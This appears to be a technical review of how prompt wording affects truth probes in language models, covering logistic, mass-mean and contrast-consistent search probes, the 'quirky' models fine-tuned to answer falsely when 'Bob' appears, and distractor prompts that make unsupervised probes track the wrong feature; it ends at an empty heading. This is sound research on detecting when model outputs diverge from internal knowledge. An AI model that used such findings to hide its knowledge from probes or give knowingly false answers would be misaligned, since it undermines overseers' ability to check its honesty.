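# Prompt sensitivity of truth probes in language models

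## What a truth probe measures and where the prompt enters

A truth probe is a small classifier that predicts whether a statement is true from the numbers a language model computes while processing it. Researchers build these probes because a model's written answers can be misleading. A model trained to imitate human text may repeat common misconceptions, and one trained to get high ratings from people may produce errors those people cannot spot. A probe doesn't rely on the written answer, but it still depends on the prompt, because changing the text around a statement changes the numbers the model computes and sometimes the probe's prediction. Prompt sensitivity is the change in a probe's accuracy, scores or direction when only the prompt changes.

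### From text to a truth score

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes one vector for each token, called the token's activation or hidden state. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model that several of the studies below use, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation. Most of these studies use activations from the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. In models that process text from left to right, an activation can depend only on its own token and the ones before it, so only the last token's activation can carry information about the whole input. Researchers therefore usually use that one.

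A linear probe turns that activation into a single number. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use a standard form. Let $h$ be the activation of a statement at the chosen layer and $\mu$ the average activation over the training set. Then

$$p(\text{true} \mid h) = \sigma\big(w^{T}(h-\mu)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The product of the truth direction $w$ with the centred activation measures how far the activation lies along $w$, and $\sigma$ maps the result into the range from 0 to 1. The same formula could be used to probe for other properties, and this probe is specific to truth only because of the data used to fit $w$.

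Logistic regression finds $w$ from examples with labels $y_i$ (1 for true, 0 for false) by minimising the cross-entropy

$$L(w) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\,y_i\log p_i+(1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\big]$$

usually with a penalty on large weights. The penalty does more work than one might expect. Poulis and colleagues train their simplest probe on 1,116 statements in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and with fewer points than dimensions many different directions will typically separate the training set perfectly. The strength of the penalty then helps to decide which of them comes out. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) leaves the logistic-regression probe out of its main analysis for this reason: until someone fixes the penalty, there is no definite answer to which features the probe relies on.

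The mass-mean probe needs no optimisation. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, take the average activation of the true statements, $\mu^{+}$, subtract the average of the false ones, $\mu^{-}$, and use the difference as the direction:

$$\theta_{\text{mm}}=\mu^{+}-\mu^{-}, \qquad p_{\text{mm}}(x)=\sigma(\theta_{\text{mm}}^{T}x)$$

where $x$ is a centred activation. Their motive was a weakness of logistic regression. Suppose the activations also encode some unrelated feature, along a direction that is not perpendicular to the truth direction. Logistic regression tilts $w$ to reduce the interference, which helps it sort the training data but makes $w$ a worse estimate of where truth itself lies. When the test data come from the same distribution as the training data, the tilt is useful, and Marks and Tegmark put it back with a correction:

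$$p_{\text{mm}}^{\text{iid}}(x)=\sigma(\theta_{\text{mm}}^{T}\Sigma^{-1}x)$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations around their class averages. They apply the corrected probe only to held-out items from the training dataset and use the uncorrected one everywhere else. The same caution applies to a new template, since $\Sigma$ describes how activations vary under the old one.

High accuracy shows that a direction separates true from false items, but not that the model uses it. Marks and Tegmark tested whether the model uses the direction by adding it to the activations of false statements and checking whether the model then labelled them "TRUE". Mass-mean directions changed the output more than the other probes' directions in seven of eight conditions, although the probes classified about equally well.

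Researchers also differ on what "true" covers. Marks and Tegmark restrict it to plain factual statements and exclude correct question answering, while others probe proposed answers to questions, including questions about the sentiment of a film review. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) point out in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* that a probe trained only on examples the model answers correctly may have learned to detect either the correct answer or whatever the model is about to output. These differ only in contexts where the model answers wrongly, so varying the prompt, although it causes problems for probes, is also a way to find out what they have learned.

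### Contrast pairs and contrast-consistent search

Both probes described so far need labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which needs none. For each clear yes–no question $q_i$, they write one text $x_i^{+}$ that answers "Yes" and another $x_i^{-}$ that answers "No". The two texts form a contrast pair, and CCS uses the fact that exactly one of them is right in place of labels.

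One of their example questions is "Are cats mammals?" Two templates turn it into four texts. The token whose activation the probe reads is in bold.

| | Answer "Yes" ($x^{+}$) | Answer "No" ($x^{-}$) |
|---|---|---|
| Template A | Q: Are cats mammals? A: **Yes** | Q: Are cats mammals? A: **No** |
| Template B | Consider the following question: "Are cats mammals?" Between Yes and No, the answer is **Yes** | Consider the following question: "Are cats mammals?" Between Yes and No, the answer is **No** |

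Within a row the texts differ in two ways: one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and one is true and the other false. A method without labels could easily latch on to the first difference. Burns and colleagues therefore normalise before they fit anything. Writing $\phi(x)$ for the activation, they compute

$$\tilde\phi(x_i^{+})=\phi(x_i^{+})-\mu^{+}, \qquad \tilde\phi(x_i^{-})=\phi(x_i^{-})-\mu^{-}$$

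where $\mu^{+}$ is now the average over all texts that end in "Yes" and $\mu^{-}$ the average over all that end in "No". They do this separately for each template, so the table above calls for four averages, each over many questions. (They also rescale the activations, which they regard as less essential. Mallen and colleagues go further and erase all linear information about which answer ends the text.)

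We can roughly model an activation under template $t$ as $m_t + y\,v_t$ plus noise, where $m_t$ is an offset due to the template and the answer word, $y$ is $+1$ for a true text and $-1$ for a false one, and $v_t$ is the direction that represents truth. With equal numbers of true and false texts, per-template normalisation removes $m_t$ by subtracting the average activation for each template. One probe then works for both templates $A$ and $B$ if $v_A$ and $v_B$ are the same, but the subtraction does not correct for any rotation of $v_t$ between templates. The procedure also requires a batch of texts in every template, so it does not help with a single statement in unfamiliar wording.

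CCS next looks for a linear probe, with weights $\theta$ and a constant $b$, whose outputs on each pair are consistent and confident:

$$L_{\text{consistency}}=\big[p(x_i^{+})-(1-p(x_i^{-}))\big]^2, \qquad L_{\text{confidence}}=\min\{p(x_i^{+}),\,p(x_i^{-})\}^2$$

The total loss is the sum of the consistency and confidence losses, averaged over all pairs. If a probe gives the cat question 0.9 for "Yes" and 0.2 for "No", its consistency loss is $(0.9-0.8)^2=0.01$, its confidence loss is $0.2^2=0.04$, and the total is 0.05. Both terms are needed because a probe that ignores its input can make either one zero. Always outputting 0.5 gives a consistency loss of 0 but a confidence loss of 0.25, while always outputting 0 gives a confidence loss of 0 but a consistency loss of 1.

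To answer a question, CCS averages the two estimates of "Yes" that the pair provides:

$$\tilde p(q_i)=\tfrac12\big(p(x_i^{+})+1-p(x_i^{-})\big)$$

For the cat question this gives 0.85. But a probe with the two outputs swapped, 0.2 for "Yes" and 0.9 for "No", has the same loss of 0.05 and gives the opposite answer, so the loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". In their evaluation, Burns and colleagues choose the reading that scores better on the test set, while Mallen and colleagues use a labelled validation set. This choice is only one bit of supervision, but it can matter a lot. Mallen and colleagues cite a finding by Roger (2023) that some probes with random weights separate true from false well once someone has chosen their sign. The loss also isn't specific to truth. Any feature that takes opposite values on the two halves of a pair can satisfy it, as later work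 proved.

### Where the prompt enters

Wording affects a probe's result at training, at testing, and in the choice of the token to read.

During training, the template shapes the activations used to learn the probe's direction. Training on template A alone can't separate the parts of the direction that are specific to A from the rest. Burns and colleagues by default train on all the templates for a dataset together, between 8 and 13 of them, while other authors use one. During testing, the direction stays fixed and the template shapes the activations it is applied to. A low score under template B could therefore come from a poor direction or from a good direction applied to activations that have shifted, and accuracy alone does not distinguish the two.

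The token position is easier to overlook. Poulis and colleagues compare a bare statement, "The city of Paris is in France.", with the same statement placed between the question "Is the following correct?" and the word "Answer:". This changes both the surrounding prompt and the last token, which is a full stop in the first case and a colon in the second. They reran the comparison with a full stop in place of the colon and got consistent results in the layers where truth directions emerge, which suggests that the punctuation did not cause the difference there. Punctuation can matter elsewhere. To choose which token to read, Marks and Tegmark copied activations from a prompt with a true statement into one with a false statement, one token and layer at a time, and recorded how far the output shifted towards "TRUE". The final word of the statement and the punctuation after it both had a strong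 effect. But when they read the final word instead of the punctuation, the main variation sometimes reflected the word itself, with statements ending in "China" grouped together whether true or false.

In the cat example the probe reads the answer word, but it could read the token just before it, where the model has the question and no proposed answer yet. Mallen and colleagues use both positions for different probes, and warn that the results are not directly comparable because the probes read different activations. *How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) uses the last token of the prompt, which follows an instruction to argue for a particular side, so the activation precedes the answer. CCS reads an activation from text that already includes the answer.

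The measured effect of a prompt depends on which layer is probed. Poulis and colleagues find that truth becomes readable at different depths for different tasks, so a comparison at one fixed layer may measure one condition at its peak and another before its peak. They probe every layer, while Mallen and colleagues use the earliest layer whose margin over guessing is at least 95% of the best layer's margin.

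### Measures of prompt sensitivity

The oldest measure in this literature is the standard deviation of accuracy across templates. Burns and colleagues compute it for each model and dataset, then average over datasets. For example, a probe that scores 82, 80, 78 and 60% under four templates has a mean of 75% and a standard deviation of about 8.8 points. A probe with a small standard deviation isn't necessarily accurate, since one that performs at chance under every template also has a standard deviation near zero.

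In the same example, the gap between the best and worst templates is 22 points. *Towards LLMs Robustness to Changes in Prompt Format Styles* (2025) computes this "spread" for model outputs over ten formats, and the same calculation works for probes. The spread is the more useful figure for someone who cannot choose the wording in advance. Adding templates can widen the spread but not narrow it, so spreads from studies with different numbers of templates are hard to compare.

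The standard deviation and the gap are both computed from average accuracy, so they can hide changes on individual questions. Two templates may each give 80% accuracy with no errors in common. Both figures are then zero, although the verdict flips on 40% of the questions. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) uses a score from Zhuo and colleagues (2024) that detects these flips. For each question, it averages the absolute difference in correctness over all pairs of prompts. That work is about model outputs, but the score can also be used on probes.

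A stricter test is to train the probe under one template and evaluate it under another. Poulis and colleagues do this with AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random true item above a random false one. A value of 0.5 is chance level, and a value near 0 means that the probe almost always ranks false items above true ones. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If the second template adds the same amount to every score, AUROC does not change, but accuracy at a fixed threshold of 0.5 may collapse. A study that reports AUROC could therefore find a probe robust while a study that reports accuracy finds the same probe fragile.

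The cosine between the directions found under two templates involves no test items at all:

$$\cos(w_A,w_B)=\frac{w_A^{T}w_B}{\lVert w_A\rVert\,\lVert w_B\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Adarsh and colleagues report the corresponding angle. For each statement, they measure the angle between the true-false activation difference with added context and the same difference without it, then average over statements. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in absolute value, so 0.2 is a weak alignment but much stronger than expected by chance. A low cosine need not mean that a probe has failed, because two nearly perpendicular probes can both classify well if truth is encoded along several directions. For logistic regression, the regularization penalty can also change the direction.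 Cosine is therefore best read together with accuracy across templates.

### Where researchers disagree

Studies disagree on whether probes are steadier across prompts than the model's own answers. Burns and colleagues report that CCS halves the standard deviation across prompts relative to zero-shot answers, the answers to which the model assigns the highest probability. More recent work is less encouraging. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) compares probes with a method that asks the model directly, and argues that representations of truthfulness rest on superficial resemblance. *Not One Belief* (2026) fits a probe on the first turn of a dialogue and applies it unchanged after the user speaks again. In Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, the probe's output changes with the answer the model keeps.

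Researchers also differ over which score changes are errors. Mallen and colleagues expect truth to be invariant to paraphrase, so by their standard the cat question should get the same score under templates A and B. Changes caused by an added premise are harder to judge. Poulis and colleagues cite work by Schouten and colleagues (2025) in which a premise placed before a statement can shift the probe's assessment of it. If the premise is relevant to the statement, a reader's assessment might reasonably shift too, and a probe whose score stayed the same would be failing to reflect relevant information.

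The remaining practical disagreement is whether combining several prompts removes the errors. One can pool templates when training the probe, or run a statement through several templates and average the scores. Averaging cancels the error that varies between templates. But if every template pushes the probe towards the same wrong feature, the average will still be wrong, even though it is stable.

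## The view that probes are steadier than the model's own answers

When a language model answers a question, its final layers turn the results of earlier layers into a prediction of the next word. That prediction depends on more than the facts, because some wordings make "Yes" more likely than "No" whatever the question, and the model can copy patterns from earlier text. A probe can read an earlier layer, where these influences may be weaker. If the model represents truth in roughly the same way under every wording, the probe's output should change less between prompts than the model's answer does.

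The main evidence for this view comes from Burns and colleagues, who varied the ordinary wording of prompts, and from Mallen and colleagues, who trained models to answer falsely on certain prompts and checked whether probes followed the false answers.

### Accuracy and spread across templates

Burns and colleagues tested six models. GPT-J predicts text from left to right, RoBERTa and DeBERTa read a whole text at once, and T5, UnifiedQA and T0 use an encoder to read the input and a decoder to write the answer. The ten datasets cover reviews, news topics, entailment between sentences, story endings, yes-no questions and physical common sense. Each dataset had 8 to 13 templates, except one for which the appendix lists only five. The researchers sampled 1,000 questions per dataset (500 for the smallest), fitted the probes on 60% of them and tested on the rest.

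They compared CCS, the unsupervised probe, with two versions of the model's zero-shot answers. The plain version picks the answer with the higher logit, the raw score that a model gives a word before it converts scores to probabilities. The calibrated version corrects for a general preference for one answer. It picks the positive answer only when

$$l_{+} > l_{-}+\gamma$$

with $\gamma$ chosen so that half of all predictions fall on each side. Logistic regression, which has the labels, shows what a supervised probe can get from the same activations. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation across templates in brackets.

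| Model | Plain answers | Calibrated answers | CCS | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 60.1 (5.7) | 64.3 (6.2) | 62.1 (4.1) | 79.8 (2.5) |
| DeBERTa | 68.6 (8.2) | 76.3 (6.0) | 78.5 (3.8) | 86.1 (2.2) |
| GPT-J | 53.2 (5.2) | 56.0 (5.2) | 61.7 (2.5) | 78.1 (2.3) |
| T5 | 55.4 (5.7) | 58.8 (6.1) | 71.5 (3.0) | 84.6 (3.1) |
| UnifiedQA | 76.8 (9.6) | 80.4 (7.1) | 82.1 (2.7) | 89.8 (1.9) |
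| T0 | 87.9 (4.8) | 90.5 (2.7) | 77.6 (3.3) | 90.5 (2.1) |
| Mean without T0 | 62.8 (6.9) | 67.2 (6.1) | 71.2 (3.2) | 83.7 (2.4) |

On average, CCS is four points more accurate than the calibrated answers and has about half their standard deviation. Logistic regression varies even less. The average excludes T0 because it was trained on nine of the ten datasets. T0 is also the only model whose calibrated answers vary less than CCS does, so a model's answers can be steady when it has been trained on the task.

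CCS has the smaller spread in all five of the other models. One of these is RoBERTa, where CCS is less accurate than the calibrated answers, so higher accuracy can't fully explain its steadiness. Sampling noise probably doesn't explain it either. With 400 test questions, chance alone moves an accuracy of 71% by about 2.3 points. Using the same questions in every template cancels part of this noise, and the rest inflates the spread of both methods, which if anything makes the ratio between them look smaller than it is. Burns and colleagues report a significance test for the difference in accuracy, but not for the difference in spread.

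### Prompts that lead the model astray

Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models. They put questions with absurd answers in front of the prompt (for example, that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon), hoping the model would imitate them and answer the next question wrongly too. In UnifiedQA, this lowered the accuracy of calibrated answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

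Those CCS figures come from the encoder. Burns and colleagues also applied CCS to the decoder, which is closer to the output. There, its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, nearly as large a drop as the one in the model's answers. The probe's steadiness therefore depended on which part of the network it read.

Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, reports a similar dependence on depth in GPT-J. He added short texts after the answer, such as "That's right!" or a request for a judgement. CCS became much less accurate on the last layer but lost less accuracy eight layers earlier. Adding a full stop made no difference, and logistic regression stayed accurate with all of the additions. He tentatively suggests that a left-to-right model keeps in its last layer mainly what it needs to predict the next word, so a distracting ending can displace information about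 the statement before it.

It isn't clear why the absurd prefix makes UnifiedQA's answers worse. Burns and colleagues found that a prefix with correct answers had a qualitatively similar effect, so the model may have done worse only because the input was unfamiliar. But on film reviews, the absurd prefix, which contains several numerical answers, made the model much more likely to output numbers, which looks like imitation. The cause hardly matters for the question of steadiness, since the answers got worse and the encoder probe did not. It matters more for the stronger claim that the probe recovers the truth while the model says something it "knows" to be false.

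The result also depends on a single model. In the other five, the prefix lowered the accuracy of the answers by less than three points or raised it. In DeBERTa, the prefix lowered the accuracy of CCS by 3.1 points and that of the answers by only 0.8.

A later test used harsher prompts, some of which asked for the incorrect answer or mentioned one of the options beforehand. Under these prompts, most models' answers were less accurate than chance. CCS and supervised probes usually lost accuracy too, but less than the answers did. The results for UnifiedQA again favoured probes the most. Under some of the harsher prompts, its probe stayed close to its normal accuracy while most of the model's answers were wrong. Overall, probes kept a weaker advantage under these prompts, and its size depended heavily on the model.

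### Models trained to err when "Bob" appears

Prompts written to mislead a model don't always work, and even when they do, it is hard to know whether the model still represents the right answer. Mallen and colleagues avoided both problems by training the error into the model. They fine-tuned eight base models on each of 12 datasets, producing 96 "quirky" models that answer correctly when the name "Alice" appears in the prompt and make a systematic error when the name is "Bob". In the addition task, for instance, the model learns to accept a sum in Bob's prompts only if its first digit is one too high, so changing only the name can change the model's answer to the same problem.

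They trained probes on Alice's prompts only and then applied them to Bob's. To score a probe, they took the AUROC of a probe for Alice's correct labels in her prompts as the ceiling, and the AUROC that comes from following Bob's errors as the floor. The share of the gap that a probe recovers is

$$\text{recovered}=\frac{\text{AUROC}-\text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{ceiling}}-\text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}$$

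A probe scores near 1 if it keeps tracking the truth and near 0 if it follows Bob's errors. The best method, logistic regression on contrast pairs, recovered 89% of the gap between the floor and the ceiling. In a harder version, the probes were trained on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones. The best probe's AUROC was then 0.79, against a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, so it recovered about 75% of the gap. CCS recovered 54%.

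Mallen and colleagues got a compatible result when they trained probes in the opposite direction. Probes that learned to predict Bob's wrong labels in his prompts did not simply track the model's output when moved to Alice's. The truth also remained readable at the final layer, where a probe given correct labels for Bob's prompts reached an AUROC of 0.862, compared with 0.867 in Alice's.

These experiments are probably the best evidence for the view, because the researchers know exactly which change in the prompt makes the answer wrong. But probes on later layers sometimes predicted the model's output instead of the truth, as in UnifiedQA's decoder, so the results depend on choosing the layer well. CCS was also much less dependable than the best supervised probe. Its recovery on the hard questions fell to 15% when Mallen and colleagues trained it on all the examples, including Bob's, which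 is how one would want to use an unsupervised method. In one model, Mistral 7B, it fell to about zero when they mixed ten or more templates.

The errors are also artificial, because they come from brief fine-tuning that taught the models to associate false answers with a name. This training may have left the original representation of truth largely unchanged. Mallen and colleagues mostly used a light form of fine-tuning that changes few parameters. With full fine-tuning, the best probe's recovery on hard questions was 69%, compared with 76% for the same set of models with the light form. Probes might have more difficulty with a model that had learned to answer falsely over a long period of training.

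### How the experimental design could narrow the spread

Burns and colleagues' comparison of CCS with the model's answers gave CCS two advantages that could make it look steadier than it is. They tested CCS on new questions but with the same templates they had trained it on, and they scored it using whichever labelling of its outputs was more accurate.

The training advantage could in principle account for any amount of steadiness. Suppose truth lies along one direction under template A and along another, 60° away, under template B, with equal noise in every direction, and that a perfectly aligned probe gets 84% of statements right. A probe trained on A alone then gets 84% under A and 69% under B. A probe trained on both templates ends up 30° from each direction and gets 81% under both, so its spread is zero even though the truth direction changes with the wording.

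The published figure of 3.2 points therefore describes wordings the probe was trained on. It is relevant to someone who will keep to a fixed set of templates, but it doesn't measure performance under a new one. In a separate experiment, Burns and colleagues did train on one template, and they report that CCS often still did well on the rest. The success of one jointly trained probe across about nine templates also shows that the representations have something in common. If the truth directions under A and B pointed in opposite ways, no single probe would work for both.

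The labelling choice can make a probe look steadier across templates if researchers make it separately for each one. Suppose a probe scores 80, 70, 40 and 30% under four templates, a standard deviation of 20.6 points. Reversing the labels for the last two templates raises their scores to 60 and 70% and lowers the standard deviation to 7.1. If researchers make one choice for the whole dataset, the standard deviation stays at 20.6, because reversing every label turns each accuracy $a$ into $100-a$ and leaves the gaps between templates unchanged. Burns and colleagues say that they choose the better labelling for "a given test set", which could mean either.

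Even choosing the labelling separately for each template would matter mainly for probes near chance. If a useless probe's accuracies are normally distributed around 50%, flipping those below 50% to the same distance above it reduces their standard deviation by about 40%. This could make CCS look steadier than it is on GPT-J, where its average accuracy is 61.7% and some datasets are probably close to chance. It should rarely matter on UnifiedQA, where the average is 82.1%. Logistic regression needs no such choice and has the smallest spread, so the labelling can't be the main reason probes look steady.

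This scoring method does make the probes' accuracy look better. When Roger scored probes with random weights this way, they averaged 75% on some of the easier datasets. Collin Burns replied that CCS reaches about 95% where random probes reach 75%, so it makes a fifth as many errors, and that he doubted random probes would do so well on most models and datasets. Both points seem right. Roger also warns of major bugs in the original code release, although he doesn't link them to the published spreads.

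### Calibration as an explanation

Probes might also beat the model's answers only because the answers use a badly placed threshold between "true" and "false". The model's output may contain the same information as the probe's.

*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) compared supervised linear probes with direct queries in GPT2-XL and GPT-J on three datasets. The probes were more accurate in all six comparisons, by margins ranging from 0.7 points (GPT-J on BoolQ, a set of general yes/no questions) to 20.6 points (GPT-J on CREAK, a set of factual claims). If the models held the right answer internally but output another, the probe and the query should confidently disagree on many questions. Such cases were rare on two of the three datasets. They were more common on CREAK, but the probe also made many errors there.

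Usually either the probe or the query was uncertain, and the probe did better because it was better calibrated. A method is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers it gives a 70% probability are right. The GPT-J probes came close to this on every dataset, but the queries did so only on SciQ, a set of science exam questions. The probes and queries also made partly different mistakes, and a weighted average of their probabilities beat the probe alone in four of the six cases.

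Liu and colleagues point out that the probes were trained on many labelled examples, while querying the model used none. When they fine-tuned GPT2-XL on question–answer pairs, its answers became more accurate than the probe on the original model by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, though the probe still led by 1.7 points on BoolQ. Much of the apparent hidden knowledge may therefore come from training on labelled examples. But each of these experiments used a single template, so they explain why probes are more accurate but provide little direct evidence about why they are steadier.

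Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, extended the explanation to changes of prompt. They asked models whether a conclusion follows from a set of premises, and recorded the margin, the logit of "YES" minus the logit of "NO". A model restricted to these two words says "YES" whenever the margin is above zero. We can write the margin under prompt $t$ roughly as

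$$m_t(x)\approx s(x)+b_t$$

where $s(x)$ reflects the evidence about item $x$ and $b_t$ is a constant due to the prompt. If $b_t$ is large enough, the model gives the same answer to everything, even though the margin still ranks valid conclusions above invalid ones. This is what happened in Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model. It said "YES" to all 1,200 items, half of which were invalid. Its margin nevertheless had an AUROC of 0.887, and a probe reached 0.964. Subtracting one fitted number from the margin raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

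Villuri and colleagues then varied the phrasing, the answer words and the order of the options in five models. Across the 90 prompts whose answer words had their ordinary meaning, accuracy fell as the offset grew (rank correlation −0.93). The AUROC of the margin varied two to eight times less than accuracy. Correcting the offset separately for each prompt reduced the standard deviation of the 4B model's accuracy from 10.7 points to 2.2. In this setting, most of the prompt sensitivity came from the offset $b_t$, and removing it required no access to activations.

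CCS gets a similar correction from per-template normalisation. Raw answers get no such correction, so a fair test should compare the probe with answers corrected for each prompt. The calibrated answers in the 2022 study were an attempt at this, but they reduced the spread only from 6.9 to 6.1 points. The ranking may have changed more between templates in those older models, or the correction may have been too coarse, since $\gamma$ can remove offsets between templates only if it is set separately for each one.

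The offset account also has limits. When Villuri and colleagues replaced "YES" and "NO" with arbitrary letters, the 4B model's margin had an AUROC of 0.03 under one order of the options. This means the ranking was almost completely reversed, which no shift of the threshold can repair. Their tasks are synthetic and their largest model has 8 billion parameters. Within those limits, the probe had little advantage over the margin in the largest model, where its AUROC was 0.008 higher, compared with 0.076 higher in the smallest.

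A probe's ranking can also change when the prompt changes. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found that standard supervised probes lost an average of 11.1 AUROC points across six trivia datasets when a longer prompt was reduced to the bare question. A constant offset in the probe's scores can't explain this loss, because it wouldn't change AUROC. The paper tentatively suggests that the most accurate probes may rely on features that predict well under one style of prompt but fail under another.

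## The view that the prompt decides which feature the probe finds

An unsupervised probe has no labels to learn from, so something else has to determine which feature it learns. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) argue that CCS and similar methods find whichever feature is most prominent in the activations. A change of wording can make a feature other than truth the most prominent, and the probe will then learn that feature. If they are right, the steady accuracy that Burns and colleagues found across ordinary templates shows only that the right feature happened to be the most prominent with those templates.

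### Why the CCS loss cannot single out truth

Take any yes/no feature of the questions, and let $h(q_i)$ be 1 for questions that have it and 0 for the rest. The feature could be whether the correct answer is "Yes", but it could also be whether the question is longer than ten words. Now define a probe by

$$p(x_i^{+})=h(q_i), \qquad p(x_i^{-})=1-h(q_i)$$

and substitute it into the two parts of the CCS loss:

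$$L_{\text{consistency}}=\big[h(q_i)-(1-(1-h(q_i)))\big]^2=0, \qquad L_{\text{confidence}}=\min\{h(q_i),\,1-h(q_i)\}^2=0$$

The confidence loss is zero because $h(q_i)$ is either 0 or 1, so one of the two numbers in the brackets is always 0. Both losses are squares, so no probe can do better than zero. The probe's answer to each question is

$$\tilde p(q_i)=\tfrac12\big(h(q_i)+1-(1-h(q_i))\big)=h(q_i)$$

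A probe that sorts questions by length therefore has the same perfect loss as one that answers them all correctly.

Farquhar and colleagues prove a similar result for imperfect probes. Given any probe and any target feature, they replace both of the probe's outputs $p$ with $1-p$ wherever its answer differs from the target. The new probe follows the target and has the same loss as the old one. Their proof needs a slightly modified confidence loss, because the original accounts for outputs near 0 but not those near 1. Swapping the two outputs, as in the cat example above, gives the same result with the original loss.

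The proofs allow the probe to be any function of the question. A real CCS probe is linear, so it may be unable to compute $h$, and its outputs never quite reach 0 or 1. The proofs also don't show that training would find such a probe. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge both limits.

The less training data there is, the less the linear form restricts the probe. In one template, 600 training questions give only 1,200 activations, few enough for a linear probe in 4,096 dimensions to fit almost any labelling of them. On new questions, the probe can keep tracking a feature only if the activations encode it. Roger's reanalysis of CCS is consistent with this. He found that the loss on test questions was sometimes above 0.2, the loss of a probe that always outputs 0.4, even though accuracy stayed high.

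A low loss is therefore no evidence that a probe has found truth. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explain why CCS tends to find prominent features. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the positions of $x^{+}$ and $x^{-}$ along some direction. After normalisation both average zero, so

$$\mathrm{Var}(X-Y)=E[X^2]+E[Y^2]-2E[XY]$$

The first two terms are large when the activations lie far from zero, which allows confident outputs. The last term adds to the variance when $X$ and $Y$ have opposite signs, which makes the outputs consistent. So a direction along which the two halves of each pair differ a lot tends to have a low CCS loss.

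Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction of greatest variance, can look for such a direction without using a consistency loss. Farquhar and colleagues found that CCS and PCA agreed on more questions than two independent methods of the same accuracy would. They cite an estimate by Emmons (2023) that PCA was 97–98% as effective as CCS in the original 2022 experiments.

### Random words and other people's opinions

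Farquhar and colleagues tested Chinchilla, T5-11B and T5-FLAN-XXL. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and processes text from left to right, and T5-FLAN-XXL is a version of T5-11B fine-tuned to follow instructions. They used one template per dataset because they had found that using several made little difference overall. In each experiment they changed only the prompt, then fitted CCS, PCA and k-means (which divides the activation differences into two clusters) with 50 random seeds each.

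In the simplest experiment, they added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the film-review prompts and "Shed" to the end of the others. In Chinchilla, all three methods fell to about 50% accuracy on the reviews. PCA and k-means predicted the added word instead, and a substantial number of the CCS probes did so with 100% accuracy. The CCS probes differed only in their starting weights, so chance partly determined which feature they learned.

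At first this result is puzzling, because both halves of a contrast pair end in the same word. A probe that simply detected "Banana" would give both halves the same output, and its consistency loss would be high. Laurito and colleagues suggest that the model also encodes the combination of the answer word and the added word. Let $a$ be $+1$ for the answer "positive" and $-1$ for "negative", let $d$ be $+1$ for "Banana" and $-1$ for "Shed", and let $y$ be $+1$ for a true text and $-1$ for a false one. A simplified version of their account is

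$$\phi \approx a\,m + d\,b + (ad)\,u + y\,v$$

Subtracting the average for each answer word removes $a\,m$. It doesn't remove $(ad)\,u$, which averages to zero because each added word appears in half the prompts. When we take the difference between the two halves of a pair, $d\,b$ cancels and we get

$$\tilde\phi(x^{+})-\tilde\phi(x^{-}) \approx 2d\,u + 2s\,v$$

where $s$ is $+1$ if "positive" is the correct answer and $-1$ if "negative" is. The added word and the correct answer now enter in the same way, and PCA will roughly follow whichever of $u$ and $v$ is longer. The truth is still there for a supervised probe to find. In the same experiment on Mistral-7B, logistic regression reached 94%.

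The size of the effect depended on the data and the model. On DBpedia, a set of topic questions, the correct answer was more prominent than the added word in Chinchilla, and PCA and k-means still found the answer. The random words affected T5-FLAN-XXL less than the other models, although some of its CCS probes still learned them.

Next, Farquhar and colleagues added a more natural distraction. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and after each review it stated that she thought the review was positive or negative, chosen at random. In Chinchilla and T5-11B, one mention of her opinion was enough for the unsupervised methods to predict it instead of the review's sentiment. One mention had too little effect on T5-FLAN-XXL, so the researchers used five, and even then the CCS probes were split between predicting Alice's opinion and predicting the correct answer.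 They note that the probes may be detecting whether Alice's word and the answer word match, which is the $ad$ term in the formula above, rather than representing her opinion.

In a third experiment, the prompt implied Alice's opinion without stating it. Every question followed the same worked examples, in which Alice identified the topic of a text correctly unless it was a company. She refused to give that answer because she opposed capitalism. In Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer for companies while doing relatively well on other topics. PCA and k-means remained accurate on companies. In T5-FLAN-XXL, the biased examples did no visible harm. In T5-11B, the CCS probes seemed mostly to distinguish companies from everything else, with or without Alice's bias.

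Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce this result in three smaller models. In Mistral-7B, none of the CCS probes followed Alice's opinion, although the model's own accuracy on companies fell from 96% to 39%. They suspect that smaller models represent her implied opinion less clearly. But following Alice's opinion isn't obviously a mistake here. The text ends by reporting which choice "Alice says", so her wrong choice is a sensible completion for the model to predict. A probe that marks that choice as true could also be correct about the full sentence, which is a claim about what Alice says.

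### Does an instruction to read literally matter?

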